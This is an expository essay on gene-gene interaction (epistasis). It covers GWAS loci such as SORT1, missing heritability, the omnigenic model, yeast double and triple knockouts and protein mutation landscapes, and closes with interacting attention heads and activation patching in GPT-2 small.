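A locus on chromosome 1 is among those most strongly associated with LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease. People with the rarer variants there have LDL levels 5 to 8 milligrams per decilitre lower, according to *Sorting through the extensive and confusing roles of sortilin in metabolic disease*. A team led by Kiran Musunuru investigated why.

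*SuRFing the genomics wave* recounts how data from about 20,000 people narrowed the search to 22 variants. The six most strongly associated lay within 6,100 letters of non-coding DNA. The team then tested whether pieces of this DNA could switch on a gene and whether proteins would bind to them. They found that one of the six, a single-letter change, creates a binding site for C/EBP, a protein that regulates genes.

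The team also had to find the gene. *Mapping Novel Pathways in Cardiovascular Disease Using eQTL Data* describes how they measured gene activity in human liver and two kinds of fat. In the liver, the locus affected three neighbouring genes. In another 62 liver samples, people with two copies of the rarer version of a linked variant had more than 12 times the *SORT1* activity of people with two copies of the common version. The fat samples showed no such difference. The team then silenced and overexpressed *SORT1* in the livers of live animals and found that it changed blood cholesterol by altering how the liver releases cholesterol-carrying particles.

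*Sortilin as a Biomarker for Cardiovascular Disease Revisited* notes that the linked variants change the activity of all three genes together, so it is still hard to say which one is responsible for heart disease. Later studies in mice and cell lines gave conflicting results on whether *SORT1* raises or lowers LDL cholesterol, and some researchers doubted that it was the causal gene at all. In *Missense variants in SORT1 are associated with LDL-C in an Amish population*, Mitok, Schueler and colleagues (2023) looked for better evidence in variants that change the SORT1 protein itself. Because these variants lie within *SORT1*, they leave less doubt about which gene is involved.

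Epistasis could have contributed to the disagreement, since different mouse strains and cell lines have different genetic backgrounds. So could differences in diet or in how researchers altered the gene. But most of the work went into identifying the variant, the gene and the tissue, even though this was a favourable case, with a strong association and a twelvefold change in activity. Height has 7,209 loci, and most have much weaker effects.

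### Missing heritability without interactions

Geneticists also had reason to suspect epistasis because early GWAS hits explained much less of the variation in traits than heritability estimates had predicted. *Heritability* is the share of a trait's variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. Researchers traditionally estimate it by comparing identical twins with non-identical ones (Young, 2019, *Solving the missing heritability problem*). The 40 loci known for height around 2010 explained only 5% of its heritability, and 18 loci for type 2 diabetes explained 6% (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019, *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*).

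Interactions were one proposed explanation for this *missing heritability*, because they can make close relatives more alike than a sum of single effects would predict. Two others were rare variants, which the early studies mostly did not measure, and the environments that relatives share.

Much of the gap closed when geneticists counted the common variants whose effects were too small to reach significance one by one. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then added rare variants, using the full genome sequences of 347,630 people from the UK Biobank, a large health research database. Across 34 traits and diseases, the sequences accounted on average for about 88% of the additive heritability estimated from relatives, with 68 percentage points coming from common variants and 20 from rare ones. For 15 traits with fairly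 precise estimates, the sequence and family estimates did not differ significantly. Some gaps remain. Estimates of the heritability of height are 71% from sequences and 88% from relatives, and for the length of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, they are 13% and 38%.

Both methods estimate additive heritability, and Wainschtein and colleagues used a model of family resemblance that tries to separate out non-additive effects, so the average gap of 12% does not measure the contribution of epistasis. Their result leaves open how much genes interact, but it weakens one argument for epistasis, because interactions are no longer needed to explain why the early hits added up to so little. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, from the genetics newsletter theinfinitesimal, compares this study with two that used different methods and data. All three estimate average additive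 heritability at about 30%.

### How a trait can be additive and still have no short explanation

If variants with tiny effects account for most of a trait's heritability, we need to explain why so many variants affect it. Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height, so most stretches of 100,000 letters of DNA contain at least one. These variants clustered only weakly in relevant pathways, although the researchers had reason to expect them to gather in a few. In schizophrenia, variants near genes active specifically in the brain had the largest effects on average, but genes active in many tissues contributed more to heritability in total because there are more of them. Genes active only in other tissues contributed little or nothing.

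Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain this pattern. In this model, a modest number of *core genes* act on the trait directly. All other genes active in the relevant cells are *peripheral* and affect the trait only by changing the activity of core genes. Since genes regulate one another in densely connected networks, most active genes are only a few steps from a core gene. A variant that slightly changes almost any of them will therefore slightly change the activity of some core gene. Pritchard has suggested that peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by about 100 to 1, so their small effects together could make up most of the heritability.

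Liu and colleagues turned this into an equation. Let Y be a person's height, or some other trait. Let x₁ to xₘ be the activity of the m core genes, and let γ₁ to γₘ be the change in the trait for each extra unit of activity. Then

Y = Ȳ + γ₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + γ₂(x₂ − x̄₂) + … + γₘ(xₘ − x̄ₘ) + ε

The bars mark population averages, and ε stands for environment and chance. Peripheral genes have no terms of their own because they act only by changing the x's. No term multiplies one gene's activity by another's, so the core genes do not interact.

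Suppose the effects of variants on the core genes also add up. A variant that changes the activity of the core genes by b₁ to bₘ then changes the trait by γ₁b₁ + … + γₘbₘ, whatever other variants the person has. For example, suppose two core genes add 2 millimetres and 1 millimetre of height per unit of activity. A variant that raises the first by 0.03 units and lowers the second by 0.01 adds 0.05 millimetres. If a second variant adds 0.02 millimetres, someone with both is 0.07 millimetres taller, so the variants don't interact. But with 10,000 variants acting on 100 core genes, a full account would still include a million small effects of variants on core genes. This is the compression problem that Hendrycks and Hiscott raise about neural networks.

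The model also explains how effects too small to detect individually can together account for most of a trait's heritable variation. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the heritable variation in a typical gene's activity comes from distant variants, which act through other genes. Such a variant can push several core genes in the same direction. If 100 equally important core genes each contribute one unit of variance to the trait and vary independently, the total is 100 units. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the total rises by 990 units, because there are 9,900 ordered pairs. This extra variance arises because the same variants affect both genes in a pair. It is easy to confuse with interactions because it involves pairs of genes, but the effect of each variant still adds to the others.

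Liu and colleagues' equation shows that a trait can lack a short explanation even if genes don't interact. They chose the simplest form for the equation, so it isn't evidence that interactions are absent in real genes.

Critics of the model have mostly attacked the idea of core genes. *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied* (2018) argues that diseases may not have a small set of core genes, and that the search for them should not guide the design of experiments. The critics think the genetic evidence fits robust biological systems with several backup mechanisms. Such systems would involve epistasis, because parts that back each other up interact. If the critics are right, interactions could be common inside cells even though sums of single effects describe populations well.

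Core genes are easier to find for some traits than for others. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that they stand out for simple traits such as the level of urate, a waste product in the blood. But a very large number of genetic variants also have small effects on urate levels. This counts against the idea that diseases have so many genetic causes only because each disease combines several simpler traits.

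### From regulators to a trait

If small effects reach a trait through regulatory networks, geneticists need to know what each gene regulates. They can now study this on a large scale with Perturb-seq, by turning down one gene per cell in many cells and recording how active the other genes become.

*Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence and colleagues, 2025) used an existing Perturb-seq screen of 9,867 genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line that resembles the precursors of red blood cells. The study sorted genes into 60 *programmes*, groups whose activity rises and falls together, and measured how turning down each gene affected each programme. To connect genes with people's traits, it used data on rare variants that disable a gene, from about 450,000 UK Biobank participants. These variants directly identify the gene involved and show whether losing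 it raises or lowers the trait.

The main trait was the amount of haemoglobin in each red blood cell. The researchers first checked *HBA1*, a gene for part of the haemoglobin molecule. Of the ten screened genes with the largest effects on the trait, seven detectably changed the activity of *HBA1*, all in the expected direction. In the finished map, the three main routes to the trait are haemoglobin production, the cell cycle and autophagy (the cell's recycling of its own parts). The map gives the right direction of effect for 43 of the 59 top genes, while guessing would get about 30 right.

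The map also accounts for the effects of some individual genes. For example, *SUPT5H* promotes haemoglobin production and restrains both autophagy and one phase of the cell cycle. All three actions raise the amount of haemoglobin per cell, which helps explain why losing *SUPT5H* has one of the largest effects on the trait. The researchers used an additive model, in which a regulator's effect is the sum of its effects through the separate programmes. They turned genes down only one at a time, so they did not measure how pairs interact. Single-gene tests were still enough to produce a map that gets the direction of most effects right.

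Genes that regulate autophagy affected the trait, but the genes within the autophagy programme had no effect on average. Ota and colleagues suggest that the activity of the programme genes may be a sign of autophagy and not a cause of the change in the trait. They also note that some of these genes seem able to compensate for one another. If so, disabling them one at a time would reveal little, just as disabling one component of a neural network reveals little when another backs it up.

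*Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* points out that a standard Perturb-seq analysis measures total effects, so the map also doesn't show whether one gene affects another directly or through intermediates. The choice of cells matters again. Ota and colleagues considered 468 traits, but the DNA active in K562 cells was enriched only for the heritability of red-cell traits. Common GWAS variants also showed a weaker link to the regulators than gene-disabling variants did. Among the top 200 regulators of *HBA1*, the odds were about twice as high as usual for a nearby GWAS hit and about six times as high as usual for a significant effect from disabling the gene.

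### How far "failed to yield pathways" is still fair

Drug developers can use a genetic finding without knowing the whole pathway. They need a gene whose product a drug can alter, and some evidence that altering it will help. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes with and without human genetic evidence linking the target to the disease. Programmes with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first phase of clinical trials to an approved drug. This ratio was higher when researchers were more confident about which gene was causal, and it reached 3.7 for evidence from inherited single-gene disorders. The size of the genetic effect made almost no difference to the ratio.

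This fits the view that identification has been the main obstacle. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) likewise found that genetic evidence more than doubled the chance of approval when the causal gene was clear. This also fits a geneticist's point in *Challenges in understanding common disease* that statins lower cholesterol even though cholesterol levels have many genetic causes. An intervention at one well-placed point in a network can work even when nobody fully understands the network.

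The success rates are weaker evidence that GWASs *led* to the drugs. Minikel and colleagues found that most of the genetic support came to light only after a drug programme had begun. For example, *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* describes the targets of glitazones and sulfonylureas, both used to treat type 2 diabetes, as ones that GWASs validated afterwards. Few associated genes have become drug targets. Of 19 genes known to cause inherited forms of diabetes or related conditions, four are targets of launched diabetes drugs. Of 862 genes from GWASs of type 2 diabetes, only three that lacked support from inherited disorders were targets of launched drugs. The number is low partly because programmes that began with genetic evidence took an average of 13 years to get from the discovery to the first trial.

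Genetics has had some success in finding pathways. Broad ones appeared early. About 250,000 participants were enough to identify the main groups of genes involved in height, long before the list of loci was nearly complete. Researchers have also worked out some loci in detail and begun to map the regulation of a few blood traits. For most individual loci, however, nobody can yet identify the causal variant, the gene and the steps from there to the trait.

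For neural networks, this history supports the first premise of the sceptical argument, that a behaviour may have a great many small causes. It gives little support to the idea that geneticists found few pathways because a gene's effect depends on its genetic background. But their methods were poor at detecting such dependence, so the shortage of pathways is not evidence that genes act independently. Evidence of independence would have to come from experiments that change genes in combination.

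## How strongly genes interact, and why population data hide it

When yeast geneticists delete genes in pairs, they find interactions involving nearly every gene in the cell. In humans, adding up the separate effects of variants accounts for most of the inherited variation that geneticists can measure, and including interactions improves the result very little. These findings are compatible because knockout experiments measure what happens inside a cell when genes are missing, while population studies measure how much people differ, which also depends on how common each variant is.

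### One mechanism in three populations

Suppose a trait appears only in people who have two variants, A and B, just as sweet peas are purple only when they have both colour factors. The trait's value is 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't. For simplicity, assume that each person has one copy of each locus, so each variant is either present or absent, and that A and B occur independently, each with frequency p.

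Neither variant has any effect alone, so in any population the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the full size of the trait. A geneticist who could only observe people would instead fit the best sum of separate effects and measure how much of the variance it explains.

1. A fraction p² of people have both variants. The trait's mean is therefore p², and its total variance is p²(1 − p²).
2. People with A have the trait if they also have B, which happens with probability p. People without A never have it. The average effect of A is therefore p. The presence of A has variance p(1 − p), so A contributes p² × p(1 − p) = p³(1 − p) to the trait's variance. B contributes the same amount, which makes the additive part 2p³(1 − p).
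3. Since 1 − p² = (1 − p)(1 + p), dividing the additive part by the total gives an additive share of 2p/(1 + p).

| Frequency of each variant | Total variance | Additive part | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.146 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0018 | 18% |

The mechanism is the same in every row. When each variant has a frequency of 0.9, their separate effects explain 95% of the variance in a trait that neither variant can produce alone. A good additive fit therefore does not show that the mechanism is additive.

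The fit works well at 0.9 because nearly everyone has B. Losing A therefore almost always removes the trait, so A seems to have a steady effect of its own. Losing the second variant has no further effect, but this is visible only in people who lack both, and they make up 1% of the population. For the other 99%, the fitted sum is close. It predicts 0.99 for people with both variants, whose true value is 1, and 0.09 for people with one, whose true value is 0. For people with neither, it predicts −0.81, while the true value is 0.

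The same formula applies to two genes that back each other up. Let A and B now be harmful variants that each disable one of the genes, so that only people with both variants show damage. If the variants are rare, say with a frequency of 0.1 each, the additive share is only 18%. But then one person in a hundred is affected, and the total variance is so small that a study could easily miss it. In population data, the sweet pea's kind of interaction is therefore hidden in the additive part, while interaction between backup genes is hard to detect because so few people have lost both.

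People have two copies of most loci, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, a post in the genetics newsletter theinfinitesimal, simulates a trait that is the product of two loci. An additive model captures 17% of the genetic variance when the variants have a frequency of 5%, and 80% when they have a frequency of 50%. The post also simulates traits in which many variants act only through pairwise interactions. When the variants' frequencies are spread evenly across the full range, additive effects account for more than 80% of the genetic variance. They account for less than half only when all the variants have frequencies below 20%.

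### The dispute over additive variance

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, asked why biologists who study pathways expect a lot of epistasis while those who measure variance find little. Part of their evidence came from twins. Identical twins share all their variants. Non-identical twins share on average half the additive effects but only a quarter of the pairwise interactions, because sharing an interaction requires sharing both variants. If effects add, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between non-identical twins, and interactions should make it more than twice. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for non-identical ones.

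A shared upbringing pushes the ratio the opposite way from interactions, so it could hide them. Hill and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that the two effects would cancel exactly. *Open problems in human trait genetics* also treats twin data as strong support for the additive model, citing a 2015 meta-analysis of virtually all twin studies published between 1958 and 2012.

The theoretical half of the paper generalises the table above. Without selection, most variants in a natural population are either rare or nearly universal, and few have frequencies near one half. Hill and colleagues found, across a wide range of models, that at frequencies where the additive share is small, the total variance is small too, so these cases contribute little to the variance summed over many loci. In the top and bottom rows of the table, for example, the additive parts sum to 0.148 and the totals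 to 0.164. The pooled additive share is therefore 90%, although no effect in either row is additive.

In Hill and colleagues' model of two genes that back each other up, the additive share is 27% if every variant has a frequency of one half, but 75% with frequencies like those expected in a natural population of 1,000. In a case that earlier researchers had published as an example of extreme epistasis, the same change in frequencies raised the additive share from 11% to 85%. But with 100 genes that can all replace one another, the additive share is practically zero at any of the frequencies they tried. Hill and colleagues argue that such systems can't be typical, because they would not explain why siblings resemble each other.

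Detailed laboratory work has found substantial epistasis for bristle number in fruit flies, yet about 80% of the genetic variance in that trait in fly populations is additive. Hill and colleagues left open how much of the additivity in general comes from variant frequencies and how much from a real shortage of interactions. They looked for a test in maize, because breeders can create maize populations in which every variant has a frequency of one half. The additive share averaged 50% in those populations and 57% in ordinary ones, a difference too small to settle the question.

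In *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance*, Huang and Mackay (2016) objected to treating a large additive variance as evidence that interactions are unimportant. The standard method fits additive effects first, attributes as much of the variance to them as it can, and attributes only the remainder to interactions.

Reversing the earlier example shows how much the order of fitting matters. Suppose the effects of A and B add, so the trait is the number of variants a person has, but a geneticist fits a single term for having both. That term also explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance, or 95% at a frequency of 0.9, because the squared correlation between two quantities is the same whichever one predicts the other. This geneticist would conclude, by the reasoning that Huang and Mackay criticise, that additive effects hardly matter.

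Huang and Mackay also analyzed the heights of 5,497 people of European ancestry. One analysis treated the rarer version of every variant as recessive, and another paired variants at random and used only the products. Both gave higher estimates of the variation explained than the usual additive analysis. Huang and Mackay do not believe that height works in either way, and they say their alternative codings have no practical use. They still recommend additive variance for predicting how relatives resemble each other and how a population will respond to selection.

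The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Hill and colleagues' claim about variance is well supported, and so is the advice they base on it, that breeders should keep selecting on additive effects. They also warn that if interactions are real, a variant's apparent effect may differ widely between populations. In the two-variant example, the apparent effect of A equals the frequency of B, so it would be 0.9 in one population and 0.1 in another. But predicting what will happen inside a particular person when a gene changes requires knowing the mechanism, which can't be inferred from the variance.

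Zuk and colleagues raised a different problem in 2012. Suppose several additive pathways contribute to a trait, and the lowest pathway determines the trait's value. A variant that improves one pathway then helps only people in whom that pathway is the lowest. Studies of relatives overestimate additive heritability for such a trait, and Zuk and colleagues called the excess *phantom heritability*. *Approaching “Phantom Heritability” in Psychiatry by Hypothesis-Driven Gene–Gene Interactions* (Rovaris, Mota and colleagues, 2013) explains that some heritability would seem to be missing even after geneticists had found every variant involved.

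The excess can be large. *Beneath the surface of the sum* gives the example of a trait with 20% additive and 40% interactive heritability, in which the interacting variants are rare. A study of unrelated people would estimate the additive heritability at 24%, but a twin study would estimate it at 78%, which is more than the 60% from all genetic effects combined.

Twin data alone cannot show how often this happens. *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis* points out that a classical twin study yields only three statistics, so it can estimate only three sources of variance, though more may contribute. In one large study of school performance, the correlation was 0.86 for identical twins and 0.49 for non-identical twins. From these, the usual analysis estimates 74% additive heritability and 12% shared environment. But 20% additive heritability, 35% interactions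 and 30% shared environment would produce almost the same correlations. As the example also shows, the main weakness of the phantom-heritability argument is that a large phantom component generally requires a large shared-environment effect too.

### Searching for interactions in human data

Direct searches in people have found little evidence of interactions between genes. *Beneath the surface of the sum* describes a study of about 3.6 million customers of the testing company 23andMe, which found no evidence of interactions among roughly 1,000 common variants associated with height. Another study tested each variant in the UK Biobank for interaction with all the others together and found, on average, fewer than one significant interaction per trait.

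Even variants with large effects seem to combine simply with the rest of the genome. Harmful variants in the genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* greatly increase the risk of breast cancer, but a woman's common risk variants seem to matter about as much whether or not she carries a harmful *BRCA* variant. A rise of one standard deviation in the polygenic score, which sums the effects of many common variants, multiplied the odds of breast cancer by 1.44 in carriers and 1.57 in non-carriers, a difference well within the range of chance. The effects add on the logit scale, so the absolute risk still rises by different amounts in the two groups.

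*Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* (2024) reaches a different conclusion. Its method tests for signs of pairwise interactions in ordinary GWAS results, where the two-variant example suggests they would appear. It found them in all 25 traits it tested in the UK Biobank and in 23 of the 25 in BioBank Japan.

Researchers can also search for interactions with neural networks, which can learn ones that nobody has specified. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict 28 traits and diseases from the DNA of 125,000 UK Biobank participants. For each trait, they trained one network with its nonlinear steps and one without them. The network without nonlinear steps can only add up genetic effects, so any advantage of the other should reflect interactions. They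 compared both with existing polygenic scores, which are also sums.

The nonlinear networks beat the additive ones by a median of about 7% in the share of variation explained. But they reached only 93.2% of the performance of the polygenic scores, even though the researchers had built the scores' weights into the networks' input. Adding data on people's environments did not change the ranking. Of the 28 traits, 21 were cancers, which may be unusual because mutations acquired during life play a large part in them. All the participants had European ancestry. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* reports an exception, a network that outperformed a linear model for type 1 diabetes, using data on more than 400,000 people.

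This test doesn't establish that human traits are additive, because even a trait that depends heavily on interactions can look nearly additive in it. Kelemen and colleagues simulated traits that came entirely from interactions among groups of four variants, with no variant having a separate effect. The nonlinear networks still beat the additive ones by only about 10%.

The test can also detect interactions that don't exist. Suppose a study has measured two neighbours of the variant that causes a trait, but not the variant itself. Having both neighbours may be a better sign of the unmeasured variant than having either one alone, so the neighbours appear to interact even though only the unmeasured variant affects the trait. Kelemen and colleagues call this a joint tagging effect. They cite a well-known report of many interactions affecting human gene activity, which turned out to be largely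 false positives of this kind. In their own simulations, nonlinear networks had a small advantage even when every effect was additive.

### Deleting yeast genes in twos and threes

Experimenters can avoid these problems by making the combinations themselves. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, tested most possible pairs of the roughly 6,000 genes in baker's yeast. Robots crossed strains that each lacked one gene and produced about 23 million double mutants. About 1,000 yeast genes are essential (the cell dies without them), so for these the team used versions that work poorly at a raised temperature. They compared each double mutant's growth rate with the product of the two single mutants' growth rates.

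Yeast with mutations in both genes of a pair grew worse than expected for about 550,000 pairs and better than expected for about 350,000. These pairs involved roughly 90% of all yeast genes. In some 10,000 of them, the cell survives losing either gene but dies without both, so testing one gene at a time would make each gene look dispensable.

These totals show that interacting genes are common, even though only a small share of gene pairs interact. The average gene had worse-than-expected growth with about 100 partners, or 2% of those tested, and better-than-expected growth with about 65. The main analyses counted only interactions above a minimum size, 0.08 on a scale where normal growth is 1, so the map provides little evidence about the many weak connections that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind.

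Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, went on to triples. They selected 151 double mutants covering a wide range of functions and crossed them with 1,182 single mutants, which they had chosen to represent the rest of the genome. Write f for growth relative to normal yeast and e(AB) for the pairwise interaction f(AB) − f(A)f(B). Their score for a triple is

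f(ABC) − f(A)f(B)f(C) − e(AB)f(C) − e(AC)f(B) − e(BC)f(A)

This is the multiplicative version of the earlier three-part formula. If each deletion alone reduces growth to 0.9 and no pair interacts, the triple mutant should grow at 0.9³ = 0.729. If it grows at 0.5, the three-way interaction is −0.229.

Among about 196,000 yeast triple mutants, 3,196 grew worse than expected. About two-thirds of these three-way interactions strengthened an interaction already seen in a pair, and the other third linked genes that had shown no connection in the paired tests. Three-way interactions were about 25% weaker than pairwise ones and about a third as frequent. But yeast has 36 billion possible triples and only 18 million pairs, so Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that the genome contains about 100 times as many three-way interactions as pairwise ones. The estimate extrapolates from a small sample, and they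 think it is probably too low.

The ratio of 100 compares all possible strains, but a single cell has only some of the mutations. If about 3% of pairs and 1% of triples interact, as Kuzmin and colleagues report, a cell that has lost five genes would have on average 0.3 pairwise interactions and 0.1 three-way ones. The two numbers are equal at 11 lost genes, and at 30 there would be about 13 pairwise interactions and 41 three-way ones. If these rates hold for genes picked at random, pairwise interactions would describe a cell with few lost genes quite well, but a description of a cell with many would have to include three-way interactions too.

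Deleting a gene is also harsher than most natural variants, so crosses between yeast strains better reflect natural variation. In a cross of two strains, each variant has a frequency of about one half among the offspring, so rarity can't hide interactions. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (Bloom and colleagues, 2015) reports the result in its title for 4,390 offspring of such a cross. But at that frequency, 67% of the variation in the two-variant trait is additive, so even a thoroughly interactive mechanism could give this result.

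A newer cross with more than two parent strains shows larger non-additive effects. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, genetic differences explain 95 to 99% of the variation in growth under ten conditions, while additive effects explain 38 to 76%, depending on the condition. A list of separate effects would therefore be a poor guide to some of these traits.

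### Mutations within one protein

Researchers can test combinations much more completely inside a single protein. They choose a few positions in its chain of amino acids, make versions with many combinations of amino acids at those positions, and measure how well each version works. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) reanalysed 20 such experiments. Each changed 3 to 16 positions and had 32 to 160,000 possible versions.

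Park, Metzger and Thornton defined the effect of an amino acid as the average score of all versions of the protein that contain it, minus the average score of all versions. A pair's effect is whatever the pair adds to the two single effects. They passed the sum of these effects through an S-shaped curve, because measurements have a floor and a ceiling. Single effects explained a median of 91% of the variation in versions held back for testing. Adding pairs raised the median to 96%, with no protein below 92%. In a typical case, three-way terms added at most about two percentage points.

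Earlier studies of some of the same proteins had reported much more epistasis. Park and colleagues attributed the difference to those studies' practice of measuring every mutation against one starting protein, which makes the results sensitive to noise and to peculiarities of that protein. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that Park and colleagues' method is mathematically equivalent to the least-squares methods used in many of the original analyses. They argued that both sides have the same results but interpret them differently.

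In the two-variant example, suppose a protein works only with A at one position and B at another, and all four combinations are equally common. By the averaging method, single effects explain 67% of the variation. But if a researcher measures effects starting from the protein with neither A nor B, both single effects are zero and the interaction accounts for the whole effect. Fitting an S-shaped curve makes the protein look even simpler than averaging does, because a steep enough curve can represent "needs both" as two separate contributions whose sum must exceed a threshold.

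Park and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a short list of terms can *predict* how these proteins work, at least at a few densely sampled positions. Their averages are weaker evidence of what a mutation will do to one particular protein, which an engineer altering that protein would want to know.

### Reading pathways from interactions

Geneticists also use interactions to infer how genes are connected, reversing the reasoning in the sweet pea and backup pair examples. If a double mutant suffers less damage than the two single mutants combined, the genes probably carry out successive steps in one pathway. If it suffers more, they probably belong to parallel pathways that can each do the job.

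Double mutants can also reveal the order of the steps, provided the single mutants look different from each other. In Bateson's mice, for example, a mouse without the agouti protein is black because nothing blocks the pigment receptor, while a mouse without a working receptor is yellow. A mouse that lacks both is also yellow. Agouti makes no difference once the receptor is gone, so it must act through the receptor. In a chain of signals like this one, the double mutant looks like the mutant for the later step. In a chain that builds a substance, it usually looks like the mutant for the earlier step, because the material never reaches the later one. A geneticist therefore has to know the type of chain before inferring the order.

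The interaction one finds between two genes can also depend on what one measures. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* (2017) describes a study that recorded gene activity across the genome, instead of growth alone, in yeast mutants lacking one or two signalling genes. Most often, different sets of genes responded to the same double deletion in different ways.

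The yeast map partly supports the rule about single and parallel pathways. Costanzo and colleagues looked at protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that work together. Of 97 complexes made mostly of nonessential proteins, 20 had an excess of gene pairs that did better than expected, as the rule predicts, and 5 had an excess that did worse. The pattern reversed in the 44 complexes made mostly of essential proteins, where 35 had an excess of pairs that did worse and none had an excess that did better. The experimenters had only weakened the essential genes, so a pathway with one weakened step still had some function left for the second mutation to destroy.

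A better-than-expected result for a pair of mutations was also generally weak evidence that the two genes shared a pathway. In about three-quarters of such pairs, the genes' products appear to work in different compartments of the cell. Some of these pairs have a general explanation, such as one mutation slowing cell division and so hiding the effect of a second defect.

A gene's whole set of interactions, called its *interaction profile*, is more informative than any single interaction. Genes in the same pathway tend to interact with the same partners, so Costanzo and colleagues compared genes' profiles. They recovered much of the cell's organisation from growth measurements alone. Genes with very similar profiles usually belonged to the same complex or pathway, those with moderately similar profiles to the same broader process, and those with weakly similar profiles to the same compartment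 of the cell.

The profiles also led to new discoveries, which shows that epistasis can reveal a pathway as well as hide one. For example, nobody knew what the essential gene YJR141W did, but its profile resembled those of genes that trim and finish the ends of RNA messages. When Costanzo and colleagues weakened the gene, the cells did this job badly. They also found that the gene's protein binds to others known to do the job.

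Three-way interactions can reveal links between cell processes that don't show up in pairwise interactions. *MDY2* and *MTC1* both seem to help move proteins around the cell, and most of their pairwise interactions were with genes for related tasks. When Kuzmin and colleagues deleted both, the double mutant also interacted with genes for copying and repairing DNA. They then found that the double mutant was unusually sensitive to hydroxyurea, a drug that interferes with DNA copying. They suspect an indirect connection, in which faulty transport disturbs signals or metabolism that DNA copying depends on.

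## How strongly the components of a neural network interact

In the neural network circuit that researchers have studied most closely, the interactions between components are often as large as the components' separate effects. This circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and picks the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers found some of its components only after removing a group of others. Researchers have also found strong interactions in other models, but their experiments don't yet show how common these are.

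### The name circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They measured the model's performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

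The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to 26 of them. Eighteen of these carry out a simple procedure:

- **Finding the repeated name.** Three *duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has occurred before. Two *previous token heads* and four *induction heads* supply the same information by a longer route.
- **Ruling it out.** Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns later heads away from "John".
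- **Copying the other name.** Three *name movers* attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.
- **Holding the answer back.** Two *negative name movers* lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from heavy penalties when it is confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the other eight heads when they checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three known name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The lead fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the right name to the output, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest *backup name movers*.

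*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to search for such backups, gives figures for the same circuit. Removing the three name movers reduces the lead of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

The 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's lead when run without the other 118. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit responds to damage as the full model does, by removing the same heads from both and comparing the results. The two stayed close when the removed heads were a random selection or one of the named groups. But when they searched step by step for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

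### What patching a component measures

Researchers usually rank components by *activation patching*. They run the model on one prompt, replace a single component's activity with its activity on another prompt, and measure how far the score falls. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fall combines the component's own effect with an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it, including the other heads in its layer and the running total that carries earlier results past it.

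Separating them takes four runs. Let Y(r, p) be the score when the rest of the network runs on prompt r and the component's activity comes from prompt p. Call the original prompt "clean" and the comparison prompt "other". Then

measured effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, other)

pure effect = Y(other, clean) − Y(other, other)

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, other) − Y(other, clean) + Y(other, other)

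The measured effect is what the model loses when one component stops carrying information about the clean prompt. The pure effect is what the model gains when that component is the only one carrying it. The interaction is the measured effect minus the pure effect. Its sign is the opposite of the sign in the damage formula, so a negative value here indicates a backup.

The size of the interaction depends on how different the two prompts are and on how curved the later computation is. To see why, suppose the component and its bypass both add to a total z, and the later layers compute some function f(z). Switching from the other prompt to the clean one changes the component's contribution by m and the bypass's by b. The interaction is then

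f(z + m + b) − f(z + b) − f(z + m) + f(z).

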